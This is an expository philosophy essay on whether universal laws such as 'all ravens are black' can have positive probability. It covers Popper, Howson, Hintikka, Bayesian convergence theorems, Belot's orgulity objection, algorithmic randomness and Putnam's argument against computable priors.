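Karl Popper argued in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that every law has probability 0, and Bruce Langtry has set out the argument step by step. If each raven has the same probability x of being black, independently of the others, then the probability that the first n ravens are black is xⁿ. When x is below 1, xⁿ falls towards 0 as n grows. Nobody is entitled to be certain in advance that all ravens are black, so x is below 1 and the law has probability 0.

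The weak point in Popper's argument is its premise that the ravens' colours are independent. If they are, observing a thousand black ravens doesn't change the probability that the next one is black, so the premise already rules out learning about unobserved ravens from observed ones. An opponent who believes in learning from experience has no reason to grant it. Langtry adds that Popper himself had a motive to question the premise, because much of his book relates a statement's logical probability to its content, and this relation fails if all laws have probability 0 whatever their content.

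Dropping independence, however, is not enough to give the law a positive probability. In Laplace's model, the ravens' colors are not independent when r is unknown, and the law still has probability 0.

Two papers in the same journal issue disagree about what Popper's argument must assume. Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, challenges the general validity of two of its three assumptions. The reply, *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006), denies that Popper needed an infinite universe and interprets him as attacking the identification of logical probability with degree of confirmation, not Bayesianism. It also uses an example from Newtonian mechanics to illustrate a more cautious argument that only some laws have probability 0 on any finite evidence. A Bayesian could accept that conclusion, because she needs only some laws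 to have positive priors.

"Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?", a 1973 paper by Colin Howson, answered Popper's general claim that it must. According to Peter Urbach's obituary *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the paper showed that the probability does not have to be zero and removed an essential plank from Popper's philosophy. Coherence does not require a zero prior, because the sister who gave credence 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to fair coin tosses obeyed all the probability axioms. Popper would have to show that her credences are unreasonable in some other way.

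### Giving the law a weight of its own

Her prior can be made less extreme by replacing the coin with Laplace's even spread. Let the law have prior p, and spread the remaining 1 − p evenly over the chances from 0 to 1. The law gives n black ravens probability 1, and the spread gives them 1/(n + 1). The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, and Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds of the law by the ratio of those two numbers:

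posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × (n + 1)

If the law's prior probability p is 0.01, its prior odds are 1 to 99. After 1,000 black ravens, the odds are 1,001 to 99, a probability of about 0.91. If p is one in a million, the same observations raise the law's probability to only about 0.001.

| Prior of the law | After 10 black ravens | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
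| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Some philosophers favour an infinitesimal prior as a compromise between zero and a definite weight. An infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. It isn't a real number itself, but it exists in other consistent number systems. Such a prior treats the law as possible, and conditionalisation can raise it, but no finite number of black ravens can raise it to an ordinary probability. If the law starts at ε, 1,000 black ravens multiply its odds by 1,001 under Laplace's spread, and 1001ε is still infinitesimal. Reaching an ordinary probability would require evidence that is infinitesimally probable on the rival hypotheses, and under Laplace's spread no finite run of black ravens is that improbable. An infinitesimal prior may let someone rank one law above another, but, like a prior of 0, it doesn't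 let her come to believe either one on finite evidence.

### Where the weight might come from

In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simple laws should get positive priors because they are simple. Their main concern was with quantitative laws, where the zero appears in another form. The curve y = ax² + bx + c is a straight line only if a is exactly 0, and an even spread over the values of a gives that single value no probability. Jeffreys later wrote laws as differential equations and measured their complexity. As Norton (2021), in *No Place to Stand*, describes it, he added up the order of the equation, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The equation for a constant, dy/dx = 0, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the one for a straight line, d²y/dx² = 0, scores 4. The prior of each complexity class falls exponentially as the score rises, so there can be infinitely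 many classes, each with a positive weight, and a total of 1. (Ray Solomonoff's prior, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs, has a similar structure.)

Norton objects that nothing in the probability calculus requires a preference for simplicity. In his example, there are ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones. Giving half the credence to each group makes each simple hypothesis ten times as probable as each complicated one (1/20 against 1/200). But giving every hypothesis 1/110 is equally coherent and removes that advantage. As he says, whether nature favours simple curves is contingent, so pure logic can't establish that it does.

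The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka kept more of Carnap's approach. In 1966 he published a two-dimensional continuum of inductive methods, which distributes probability first over general descriptions of the world, called constituents, and then over individuals. A constituent lists the kinds of thing that exist and rules out any others.

With the single predicate "black" there are three constituents for a world that is not empty: everything is black, nothing is black, or there are things of both sorts. Hintikka's extra parameter, α, sets their priors. Each constituent gets a prior in proportion to the probability that α individuals, drawn according to Carnap's rule, would fit it. With Carnap's λ at 2, α individuals are all black with probability 1/(α + 1), and they always fit the constituent with both sorts, which excludes nothing. The mixed world therefore starts α + 1 times as probable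 as the all-black world. Under the mixed world n black individuals have probability 1/(n + 1), so after observing them the odds are

"everything is black" against "both sorts exist" = (n + 1)/(α + 1)

The law becomes more probable than not once n exceeds α. If α is 0, all three constituents start at 1/3. If α is a million, the law becomes more probable than its rival only after more than a million favourable cases. As α grows without limit, the method approaches Carnap's, and the probability of laws approaches 0.

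Two predicates, "raven" and "black", produce four kinds of thing and 15 constituents. "All ravens are black" is true in the seven constituents that contain no non-black ravens, including three that contain no ravens at all, so its prior is 7/15 when α is 0. After a black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven have been observed, only two constituents remain possible, the one with exactly these kinds and the one with all four. If Carnap's rule within each constituent starts with one imaginary observation of every kind that the constituent allows, the odds in favor of the law after n objects are (n + 3)/3. The law's probability is then 2/3 after three objects and 0.997 after a thousand.

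A probability of two-thirds is high after only three objects, and most of it comes from the equal weights. These weights also depend on the vocabulary. If we add the predicate "male", there are eight kinds and 255 constituents, 63 of which contain no non-black ravens. The prior that all ravens are black then drops from 0.47 to 0.25 without any new evidence about ravens.

In Carnap's continuum, λ stays fixed whatever the evidence. Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, adds to Carnap's system a correction rule that adjusts the inductive method itself as evidence comes in. Such a rule could help, since the law that all ravens are black had probability 0 only because the probability of the next raven not being black shrank too slowly. In an invented example, γ = 1/2 and λ falls to 2/(n + 1) after n black ravens. The probability that the next raven is not black then runs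 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/14, 1/22 and so on. The sum of these terms is finite, and multiplying together the probabilities that each successive raven is black gives an endless run of black ravens a prior of about 0.24.

Holm combines his rule with a constructive account of truth, on which a sentence can be true only if somebody could in principle come to know it. Truth in an infinite domain must then depend on truth in successive finite domains. Together, the rule and the account give laws in infinite domains positive priors. A realist, who thinks a law can be true of all ravens whether or not anyone could know it, can also use a changing λ, but she would have to work out separately what prior it gives to the law as she understands it.

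### Late exceptions

All these proposals aim to get the prior above zero. C. D. Broad (1944), in an essay on the philosopher G. H. von Wright, stated what else a law needs if its instances are to raise its probability. The relation between one step and the next is

p(law, given n + 1 black ravens) = p(law, given n black ravens) / p(the next is black, given n black ravens)

So the probability of the universal statement rises only if it was above 0 and the next raven was not already certain to be black. Hardly anyone is certain of the next raven's color, but we can build a prior that makes it certain in advance that each raven will be black, and observing black ravens then leaves the probability unchanged.

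For any number n, say 1,000, a prior can give the law that all ravens are black probability p and put all the remaining credence on the hypothesis that the first n ravens are black and some later one is not. Under both hypotheses, the first n ravens are certain to be black, so observing that they are has probability 1. By Bayes's theorem, the law's posterior is p × 1/1 = p, so observing 1,000 black ravens doesn't change its probability. The same construction works for n = 1,000,000.

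The prior in this proof is contrived, but more natural-looking ones have nearly the same effect. Everything turns on how the credence against the law is distributed over the position of the first exception. Write L(n) for the prior credence that the first n ravens are black and a later one is not. The posterior of the law after n black ravens is then

p / (p + L(n))

Under Laplace's spread, L(n) is (1 − p)/(n + 1), which falls quickly. Suppose instead that L(n) is (1 − p)/(1 + log₁₀(n + 1)), so that each tenfold increase in n adds about 1 to the denominator. This prior still treats all ravens alike, and L(n) still goes to 0. With p = 0.01, observing 999 black ravens raises the law's probability to only about 0.04, compared with about 0.91 under Laplace's spread. Reaching 1/2 would take about 10^98 black ravens.

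Carnap's symmetry condition forbids treating the thousand-and-first raven differently from the first, so it excludes the prior that puts every exception after raven n, but it allows the logarithmic prior. A believer can get the same values of L(n) by spreading her remaining credence over the chance r, as Laplace did, but concentrating it much more near r = 1. She can also put all of that credence on a single chance of 0.999999 that any given raven is black. A thousand black ravens then have a probability of about 0.999 even if the law is false, so observing them raises the law's probability only from 0.01 to 0.01001.

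Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" makes a late-exception hypothesis look like a law. In Maher's version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These observations can't change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, so if the green hypothesis is more probable at t, it was more probable by the same factor at the start. Carnap kept grue out of his basic vocabulary because it mixes colour with time. Maher defends this as a sensible choice of starting concepts, and perhaps it is, but it is still a decision to favour one hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

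A "strong prior" for a law therefore means a fixed weight for it against its late-exception rivals, which a high value of p does not guarantee. For the law to be more probable than not after n favourable cases, p has to exceed L(n). For it to reach 0.95, L(n) must be no more than p/19. The believer who went from 0.01 to 0.91 with Laplace's spread satisfied this kind of condition before she saw a single raven. Her prior for a first exception somewhere after the thousandth raven was less than 0.001, so she already considered the law about ten times as probable as all the late-exception hypotheses together. The thousand ravens eliminated the hypotheses with early exceptions and left that ratio alone. (For a single prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition, L(n) does go to 0 as the data grow without end, but the axioms set no limit on how long this takes.)

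### Does every method of induction need such an assumption?

Bayesians usually answer that any method of generalising from a thousand ravens to all ravens must favour some continuations of the data over others, and that the Bayesian at least writes the preference down as a number. Howson (2013), in *Hume's theorem*, takes this view further. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past observations cannot justify beliefs about unobserved cases without an assumption linking the two. Critics often say that Hume overlooked probability. Howson replies that an elementary consequence of the probability calculus fully supports Hume's argument, and that Bruno de Finetti's results about symmetric priors do not refute it.

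We can test the Bayesian reply against a method without priors. A classical statistician who has seen 1,000 black ravens can calculate that if the chance of a black raven were below about 0.997, she would see such a run less than 5 per cent of the time, so she rejects all the lower chances. She assigns no prior, but she does assume that there is one fixed chance and that the ravens are independent given that chance, which excludes the hypothesis that the exceptions begin at raven 1,001. Even then she has not established that all ravens are black, because her test does not reject a chance of 0.999. The Bayesian reply holds up in this case, since she has also made an assumption about late exceptions and has reached a weaker conclusion with it.

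In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton agrees that any logic of induction must restrict what can happen more tightly than logical consistency does, since otherwise it would not be inductive, but he rejects what Bayesians conclude from this. If the restriction is contingent, it will hold in some domains and fail in others, and he thinks nobody has found a single fact about the uniformity of nature that is both true and informative enough to license induction everywhere. He concludes that local facts license inferences and that we should not look for a universal calculus. For example, a chemist may determine an element's melting point from one pure sample, because chemists know that pure samples of an element share a melting point. An ornithologist who has seen one black bird can't generalize about plumage in the same way, because ornithologists don't know that plumage is similarly uniform.

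Norton also argues that the calculus can't supply the missing restriction by itself. In an example from *No Place to Stand*, police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. If they may use only the logical relations between the hypotheses, they must treat the cities alike and give each a probability of 1/3. But if they divide Boston into 1,000 hiding places and each of the other cities into ten, and treat the hiding places alike, Boston's probability rises to 1000/1020, or about 0.98. Subdividing New York more finely instead would favor New York. *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* proves the general result that a calculus with no outside input either never settles on stable values under such refinements or gives the same trivial answer to everything. Hintikka's prior for the ravens had the same weakness, since it fell by almost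 half when "male" was added to the vocabulary.

This defeats anyone who hopes to derive the right prior for a law from logic alone, but it does much less harm to a Bayesian who never expected to. According to the BSPS obituary, Howson treated the axioms of probability as laws of consistency comparable to those of deductive logic. On that view the prior is a premise, and nobody faults deductive logic for not supplying its own premises. Norton replies that the posterior then mixes support with opinion, so it no longer measures how strongly the evidence supports the law. This is a fair description of the two believers with priors of 0.01 and one in a million. After seeing the same thousand ravens, they have posteriors of 0.91 and 0.001, and nothing in the evidence or the probability calculus favours one believer over the other.

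It is less clear that local facts put Norton in a better position. Laplace qualified his sunrise calculation by adding that the odds of another sunrise are far greater for someone who understands what produces the days and the seasons. That person relies on the kind of background knowledge Norton has in mind. But most of this knowledge consists of the laws of mechanics, which are also universal statements supported by finitely many observations. Anyone who came to believe those laws also had to discount the possibility that they would hold for five thousand years and then fail.

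## Does a Bayesian learn in the long run whether a universal statement is true?

After a thousand observations, the two believers had credences of 0.91 and 0.001 that all ravens are black. After a billion black ravens, both credences would be above 0.999. Bayesians since Leonard Savage in the 1950s have cited results like this when critics call their theory too subjective. They accept that priors differ, but argue that enough shared evidence makes people's credences converge. That argument rests on convergence theorems, one of which covers every sentence of a language at once, including those with "all" and "some".

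### What Gaifman and Snir proved

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, start from a language that contains arithmetic and a few empirical predicates, such as "raven number n is black". Their models, which they call worlds, all have the natural numbers as their domain, so every object has a name. The worlds agree about arithmetic and differ only in which numbers the empirical predicates apply to. Gaifman and Snir also require credences to satisfy the Gaifman condition.

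The believer gathers evidence by going down a list of sentences and finding out whether each is true. The list has to separate the worlds, meaning that for any two different worlds, some sentence on the list is true in one and false in the other. If "black" is the only empirical predicate, the list "raven 0 is black", "raven 1 is black", and so on, separates them. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) gives an example of evidence that doesn't separate the worlds. Someone who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin will learn which way it is biased, but never whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

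Write eₙ for everything the believer has found out after n sentences. If the list separates the worlds, two things follow:

- For every sentence h, in almost every world, p(h | eₙ) tends to 1 if h is true there and to 0 if h is false there.
- Suppose a second believer, with prior q, gives probability 0 to exactly the same sets of worlds. Then in almost every world, the largest difference between p(h | eₙ) and q(h | eₙ) for any sentence h tends to 0.

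"Almost every world" means every world in some set that has probability 1 under p, the believer's own prior.

Gaifman and Snir prove the same result for testing procedures, in which the believer chooses each sentence to check based on what she has found so far, instead of fixing the list in advance. If she cares only about some sentences, her tests need only separate the worlds that differ on those. For example, she can learn what proportion of people approve of a president by questioning a random sample.

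### Why the credences settle

Conditionalisation makes today's credence an average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely each is. The woman with the urn had a 3/4 chance of her credence rising to 2/3 and a 1/4 chance of it falling to 0, which average to her starting credence of 1/2. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is another example.

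A Bayesian's credence in h is, by her own probabilities, a martingale between 0 and 1, and she must give probability 0 to its swinging back and forth for ever between two fixed values. Treat the credence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if h is true. A gambler buys a ticket whenever the price is 0.4 or less and sells it when the price reaches 0.6. He gains at least 0.2 on each completed round and can lose at most 0.4, on a last ticket he never sells. The game is fair, so his expected profit is 0, and the expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. This means that infinitely many rounds have probability 0. The same argument works for any other pair of prices. It is enough to consider rational prices, which form only countably many pairs, so by countable additivity the probability that the credence swings for ever between any such pair is 0.

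The limit must also be h's truth value. Because the evidence separates the worlds, for any ε > 0 some statement about finitely many findings matches h except in a set of worlds with prior probability at most ε. For the sister who gave half her credence to "all ravens are black" and half to fair coin tosses, "the first ten ravens are black" matches the law except in a set of worlds with prior 1/2048. It follows that her credence in h will on average end up within 2ε of h's truth value. The existence of such a statement also depends on countable additivity, in the form of the Gaifman condition, under which the probabilities of finite statements determine the probability of a sentence that begins with "all".

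### A world where the believer never learns

A Bayesian with Laplace's uniform prior gives "all ravens are black" probability 0 and keeps it at 0 forever, even in a world where every raven is black. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows exceptions in a set of worlds with prior probability 0. If "black" is the only empirical predicate, there is only one world where every raven is black, and it belongs to that set because she gave it probability 0.

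Her other credences also behave strangely in that world. One example is her credence that the number of the first non-black raven, counting from 1 and written in binary, has an odd number of digits. After n black ravens, her credence that the first exception lies somewhere from a to b − 1 is (n + 1)(1/a − 1/b), for any a above n. Adding this up over the numbers with an odd number of digits gives 2/3 after 1,023 black ravens, 1/3 after 2,047 and 2/3 again after 4,095. If every raven is black, her credence keeps swinging like this forever, which she was certain beforehand would not happen.

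Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, shows that credences are certain to settle, and not just with probability 1, if and only if the prior probability of what the believer learns stays above some fixed positive number. The Laplacian's prior for n black ravens was 1/(n + 1), which falls towards 0 as n grows, whereas the sister's was never below 1/2. For credences to be certain to settle in every world, a believer would have to give every possible body of evidence a prior above one fixed minimum, which Nielsen calls an extremely strong requirement. Nobody who considers every sequence of colours possible can meet it, because the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n colours share a total credence of 1, so at least one of them gets 2⁻ⁿ or less.

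According to Nielsen, Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that the convergence theorems describe only what Bayesians believe about their own future success. Gaifman and Snir were aware of this limit and call their result an "inner justification" that does nothing to justify the particular prior. Brian Skyrms has replied that a believer can't sensibly ask why she should think the real world lies outside a set of probability 0, because that probability is her own degree of belief. This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whether to trust her.

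The theorem's claim about agreement has the same limitation. Suppose a second person gives the law a prior of 0.01 and spreads the rest as the Laplacian does. Once a non-black raven turns up, all their credences are identical. The Laplacian is certain that one will turn up, so she is certain that they will come to agree. The second person thinks there is a 0.01 chance that they never will. If the law is true, the second person's credence in it approaches 1 while the Laplacian's stays at 0.

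Giving the law a positive prior removes it from the exceptional set. Hutter and colleagues defend this by appeal to Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability 0 singled out in advance will not happen. Anyone who accepts the principle and thinks a law might be true must give it a probability above 0. Even with a positive prior, the theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes. Gaifman and Snir say that without further assumptions nobody can estimate how long the long run is, and the prior under which it took about 10^98 black ravens to raise the law's probability from 0.01 to 1/2 satisfies all their conditions.

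### All, some and infinitely many

How well a Bayesian can do also depends on the statement. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* draws on the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who sorts hypotheses by how data can verify or refute them.

A single case can refute "all ravens are black", so the guessing method used for Goldbach's conjecture works here too. Someone who answers "true" until a counterexample turns up reaches the right answer in every world. A Bayesian also does so in every world, not just almost every world, if she gives the law a positive prior, satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every finite sequence of colours a probability above 0.

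A single white raven is enough to verify "some ravens are white". This statement is the negation of "no ravens are white", so the same priors succeed for both. The danger is that the believer stays too confident that some ravens are white when none are, as the Laplacian stays too confident that some ravens are not black in a world where all of them are.

"Infinitely many ravens are white" is harder to learn. It is a universal statement with "some" inside it: for every place on the list, some later raven is white. No finite set of observations proves or refutes it, and no method of any kind settles on the right answer in every world. To see this, imagine a demon who controls the data. He shows white ravens until the method answers "infinitely many", then black ravens until it answers "finitely many", and then repeats the cycle, showing at least one white raven each time. Because he keeps showing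 the same color until the method switches, it either sticks with a wrong answer or switches answers forever.

A Bayesian can still choose, through her prior, the worlds in which she fails. If she treats each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin, she is certain that infinitely many are white, so she is wrong in exactly the worlds where only finitely many are. Alternatively, she can give each world with finitely many white ravens its own positive prior, because those worlds can be listed. If one of them is the real world, the prior probability of her total evidence falls towards that world's prior as the evidence grows, so her credence in "finitely many" tends to 1. If she also keeps some credence in the coin hypothesis, she does not start out certain of either answer, and her failures are all in worlds with infinitely many white ravens. In Kelly's terms, she verifies "finitely many" in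 the limit, which no method can do for "infinitely many".

### Belot's charge

Belot uses topology to measure how common failures are, treating two worlds as close if their data agree for a long time. He doesn't use the believer's own prior, because it always gives the failures a total probability of zero.

This notion of size can be explained with a game in which two players build an endless sequence of colours by taking turns to add a finite block. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. (The official definition is different but, as Belot notes, equivalent.) Any set whose members can be written in a list is meagre, because on his nth turn the second player can add a block that makes the finished sequence differ from the nth sequence on the list. Belot counts meagre sets as small, and he calls a property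 typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

He considers believers who are open-minded about a question such as whether only finitely many ravens are white. Whatever such a believer has seen so far, some further data would raise her credence to 1/2 or above and other data would lower it below 1/2. For example, she might put half her credence on the fair coin and half on the listed worlds with finitely many white ravens, with 9/10 of that second half on the all-black world, 9/100 on the next world, and so on. After five black ravens, her credence in "finitely many" is above 0.96. If the next three ravens each contradict whichever listed world is heaviest at that point, her credence falls to about 0.2 or less, because the listed worlds together lose at least eight-ninths of their weight each time while the coin loses only half. A long enough run of black ravens then raises it again.

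In the game, the second player can use each of his turns to push an open-minded believer's credence below 1/2 and back above it, so the finished sequence makes her keep changing her mind forever, whatever the first player does. The set of sequences on which she succeeds is therefore meagre, and by Belot's standard she typically fails. Yet by the convergence theorem she is certain that she will succeed. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He adds that Bayesians can be modest when the evidence doesn't separate the hypotheses, as with the nickel and the quarter. But they can't rate their chances of success lower on a hard question than on an easy one.

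The same thing happens in ordinary statistics. Belot reports results that David Freedman proved in the 1960s about processes whose outcomes have fixed but unknown chances. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a believer who rules out no region of the possible chances will home in on the true ones. With infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors still rule out no region, but they lead to the truth for only a meagre set of chance hypotheses. For any two hypotheses, some prior that leaves the first open will nevertheless lead the believer to the second when the first is true. Priors that always succeed do exist, and close relatives of them generalise Carnap's continuum. (Belot later turned to learners whose priors a program can compute, a case that belongs to the next section.)

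### Should a Bayesian care about topology?

In a typical sequence, in Belot's sense, the proportion of white ravens never converges, because the second player can use each turn to push it above 0.9 and then below 0.1. Anyone who based her credences on topology would therefore have to be certain that a coin's frequency of heads never converges. Simon Huttegger, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, argues that topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief, and that no general principle connects them in the way Belot needs.

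Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that such replies often attack conditions Belot never endorsed. They find a better argument in Belot by comparing his complaint with Bruno de Finetti's case against making countable additivity compulsory. De Finetti complained that the axiom forbids treating all the tickets in an infinite lottery alike, which looks perfectly reasonable. Belot can similarly complain that a reasonable person may give some credence to failing, which the standard theory forbids whenever the evidence separates the worlds. He doesn't have to claim that believers should expect to fail.

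Huttegger proposes to ignore any distinction between events that only infinitely many observations could reveal. He uses metric Boolean algebras, where the distance between two events is the probability that exactly one of them happens, and events at distance 0 count as the same event. The believer can then claim success over finite horizons. The sister, for example, can say with credence 2047/2048 that after ten ravens her credence in the law will be within 0.001 of its truth value. This claim is more modest than certainty about the infinite long run, and arguably more useful. But for the Laplacian, "all ravens are black" is at distance 0 from a contradiction, so she can no longer describe the world in which she fails.

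Adam Elga's reply, according to Zaffora Blando, is to drop countable additivity and keep only finite additivity. Suppose a woman gives credence 1/2 to the law and 1/2 to the hypothesis that exactly one raven is not black. Like de Finetti, she treats every position for that raven alike and gives each one probability 0. She is then certain, for every n, that the first n ravens are black, so seeing them doesn't move her credence in the law from 1/2. If the law is true, she never learns that it is. She is coherent by the weaker rules, and she gives credence 1/2 to failing in this way.

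This answers Belot's charge directly, since the theory no longer forbids humility. It also removes the general guarantee that Bayesians had used against the charge of subjectivity, although believers whose priors are countably additive still have it. The woman's humility also means that she can't learn the law from its instances, because her prior violates the Gaifman condition.

Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks where Belot's objection applies. She considers believers whose priors give every finite sequence of data a positive probability. They succeed in every world on questions that finite data can settle, such as whether the first hundred ravens are black. They succeed in a typical set of worlds if one case can refute or verify the hypothesis, or if some method can decide it in the limit. Success is always untypical on some harder questions, at least for believers whose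 priors a program can compute. "Only finitely many ravens are white" is the simplest kind of hypothesis for which this can happen.

By this classification, "all ravens are black" is safe, but that is little help to anyone who hopes to confirm it. The Laplacian's prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, and she fails only in the all-black world. A single world is always a meagre set, so her success on this question is typical by Belot's standard, although she can never come to believe the law if it is true. The only world where the law holds is negligible by both measures of size, her own prior and the topology.

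### Data that are random for a prior

The convergence theorem guarantees success on a set of worlds with probability 1 but doesn't identify those worlds. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, trace this complaint about "probability 1" results back to Hermann Weyl in 1916. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness to answer it for believers whose priors a program can compute.

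A data stream (an endless sequence of observations) is random for a prior if no program can find a regularity in it to which the prior gives negligible probability. In Per Martin-Löf's version, a test is a program that describes a series of sets of streams, specifying each set by how its members begin. The nth set has prior probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A stream fails the test if it belongs to all of these sets, and it is random if it passes every test. For a believer who thinks a fair coin settles each raven's colour, one test has as its nth set the streams whose first n pairs of neighbouring ravens match in colour. This set has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a stream in which every second raven has the same colour as the one before it is not random for her. There are only countably many programs, so the streams that fail some test have total probability 0.

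For a fair coin, a random stream is haphazard from one toss to the next but orderly overall. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, stresses that it has to obey statistical laws, such as the law that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2. For other priors, a random stream may not look haphazard at all. The all-black stream is not random for the Laplacian, because it fails the test whose nth set is "the first 2ⁿ ravens are black", which has probability 1/(2ⁿ + 1). But it is random for someone who gives the law that all ravens are black a prior of 0.01. Every set that contains the stream then has a probability of at least 0.01, and the seventh set of a test must have probability at most 1/128, so the stream cannot be in the seventh set of any test.

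Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) summarise the main result in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*. Believers with computable priors are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random streams. The result has several versions because a wider class of questions requires a stricter notion of randomness. The 2024 paper also identifies cases in which a program can calculate how fast the credences converge, which partly provides the estimate that Gaifman and Snir said was missing.

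The result fully answers Weyl's complaint, because it shows that every stream in the exceptional set has a pattern that some program could detect and to which the believer had given probability zero in advance. It answers Belot less well. For priors that give every finite sequence a positive probability, the streams that are random in the weakest of the usual senses are also typical in Belot's sense, and on them the believer converges to the truth about any quantity that a program can approximate on almost all streams. But the streams that are random in Martin-Löf's sense form a meagre set. Zaffora Blando gives an example of a question on which success is untypical, which is whether the data stream is random in Martin-Löf's sense. The believer is certain that it is and stays certain whatever she sees, so she is wrong about a typical stream.

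Results on Freedman's problem are also mixed. In *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, believers find the true chances if those chances are themselves random in Claus Schnorr's sense. They also prove that believers fail on some computable chance hypotheses, meaning ones a program can describe.

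None of this gives the Laplacian a reason to think that the actual stream is random for her prior. That is an assumption about the world, of the kind Hume said induction needs. Zaffora Blando describes it as a belief about the uniformity of nature. Two believers share it if they agree on which streams are random, and she proves that if their priors are computable, they are then almost sure to end up with the same credences. This holds for all the main notions of randomness except the weakest. The believers who start at 0.01 and one in a million agree on which streams are random, and the Laplacian disagrees with them only about the stream in which every raven is black.

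## Can a computable prior allow for every pattern in the data?

Nobody learns a law that her prior ruled out, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that anyone who predicts by following a program must rule out some laws. For any such program, there is a perfectly regular sequence of observations that it never learns to predict.

Putnam aimed his argument at Carnap's inductive logic, but it applies to every computable prior. We can record ravens in the order we observe them, with 1 for a black raven and 0 for any other. A sequence is computable if some program can print it, symbol by symbol, forever. The all-black sequence 1, 1, 1, … is computable, and so is the sequence with a 1 in every prime-numbered place and a 0 everywhere else. Every computable sequence obeys a law that someone could state, namely that for every n, its nth symbol is the nth symbol the program prints.

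### Putnam's diagonal argument

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg explains that Putnam made two demands on an ideal method of induction. If the data follow a computable sequence, the probability the method assigns to the correct next symbol must eventually stay above 1/2. The method must also be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam proved that no prior meets both demands.

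Suppose a program calculates, for any finite run of 0s and 1s, the probability that the next symbol is 1. We can use it to build a sequence that it predicts badly. If the program's probability that the first symbol is 1 is above 1/2, we write 0. Otherwise, we write 1. We choose each later symbol in the same way, running the program on the symbols written so far. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. But the original program gives each symbol in it a probability of at most 1/2, so it fails the first demand.

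Laplace's rule of succession is an easy case:

| Symbols so far | Probability of 1 | Symbol we write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |

The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an obvious pattern. Laplace's rule never detects it because the rule uses only the number of symbols of each kind, not their order. After 1,001 symbols, it still gives the next symbol, a 0, a probability of 501/1003, just under 1/2.

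A believer who notices this can fix her prior, for example by giving half her credence to the alternating sequence and half to Laplace's prior. But her new prior is also computable, so we can repeat the construction. It now produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which alternates from the third symbol onwards, and the new prior never learns that sequence either. If she adds this sequence to her prior too, the construction produces a third one that she never learns, and the same happens after every further addition.

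A program can generally only approximate a computable probability, and no approximation, however close, can show that the probability is exactly 1/2. We can avoid this problem by calculating each probability to within 0.05 and using the estimate to choose the next symbol. The sequence is then computable, and the prior never gives the next symbol a probability above 0.55. This bound is enough to show that no computable prior becomes confident about every computable sequence, though the gap between 0.5 and 0.55 matters later.

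Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that individuals come in any order. If he took order into account, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a law about the prime-numbered places, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Considering only laws of finite span blocks Putnam's argument, because a program can list every exact law of this kind. A computable prior can therefore give weight to all of them, and the sequence that defeats this prior will not obey any of them. But Laplace's rule still cannot learn some of these laws, such as "each symbol differs from the one before", which has a span of one. Putnam also thought that scientists could discover the law about primes if it were true, and in that case a reconstruction of their methods should be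 able to do so too.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, published a theory meant for learning every computable pattern. In its simplest version, the prior is a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses, including those that give only probabilities for the next symbol. Each hypothesis has a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1, which is possible because there are only countably many programs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that, according to each hypothesis in the mixture, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 to the probabilities that hypothesis gives.

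No program can calculate this mixture, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Many programs that look like hypotheses get stuck and never produce the next value. Any program for removing the faulty ones would either miss some or also remove good ones.

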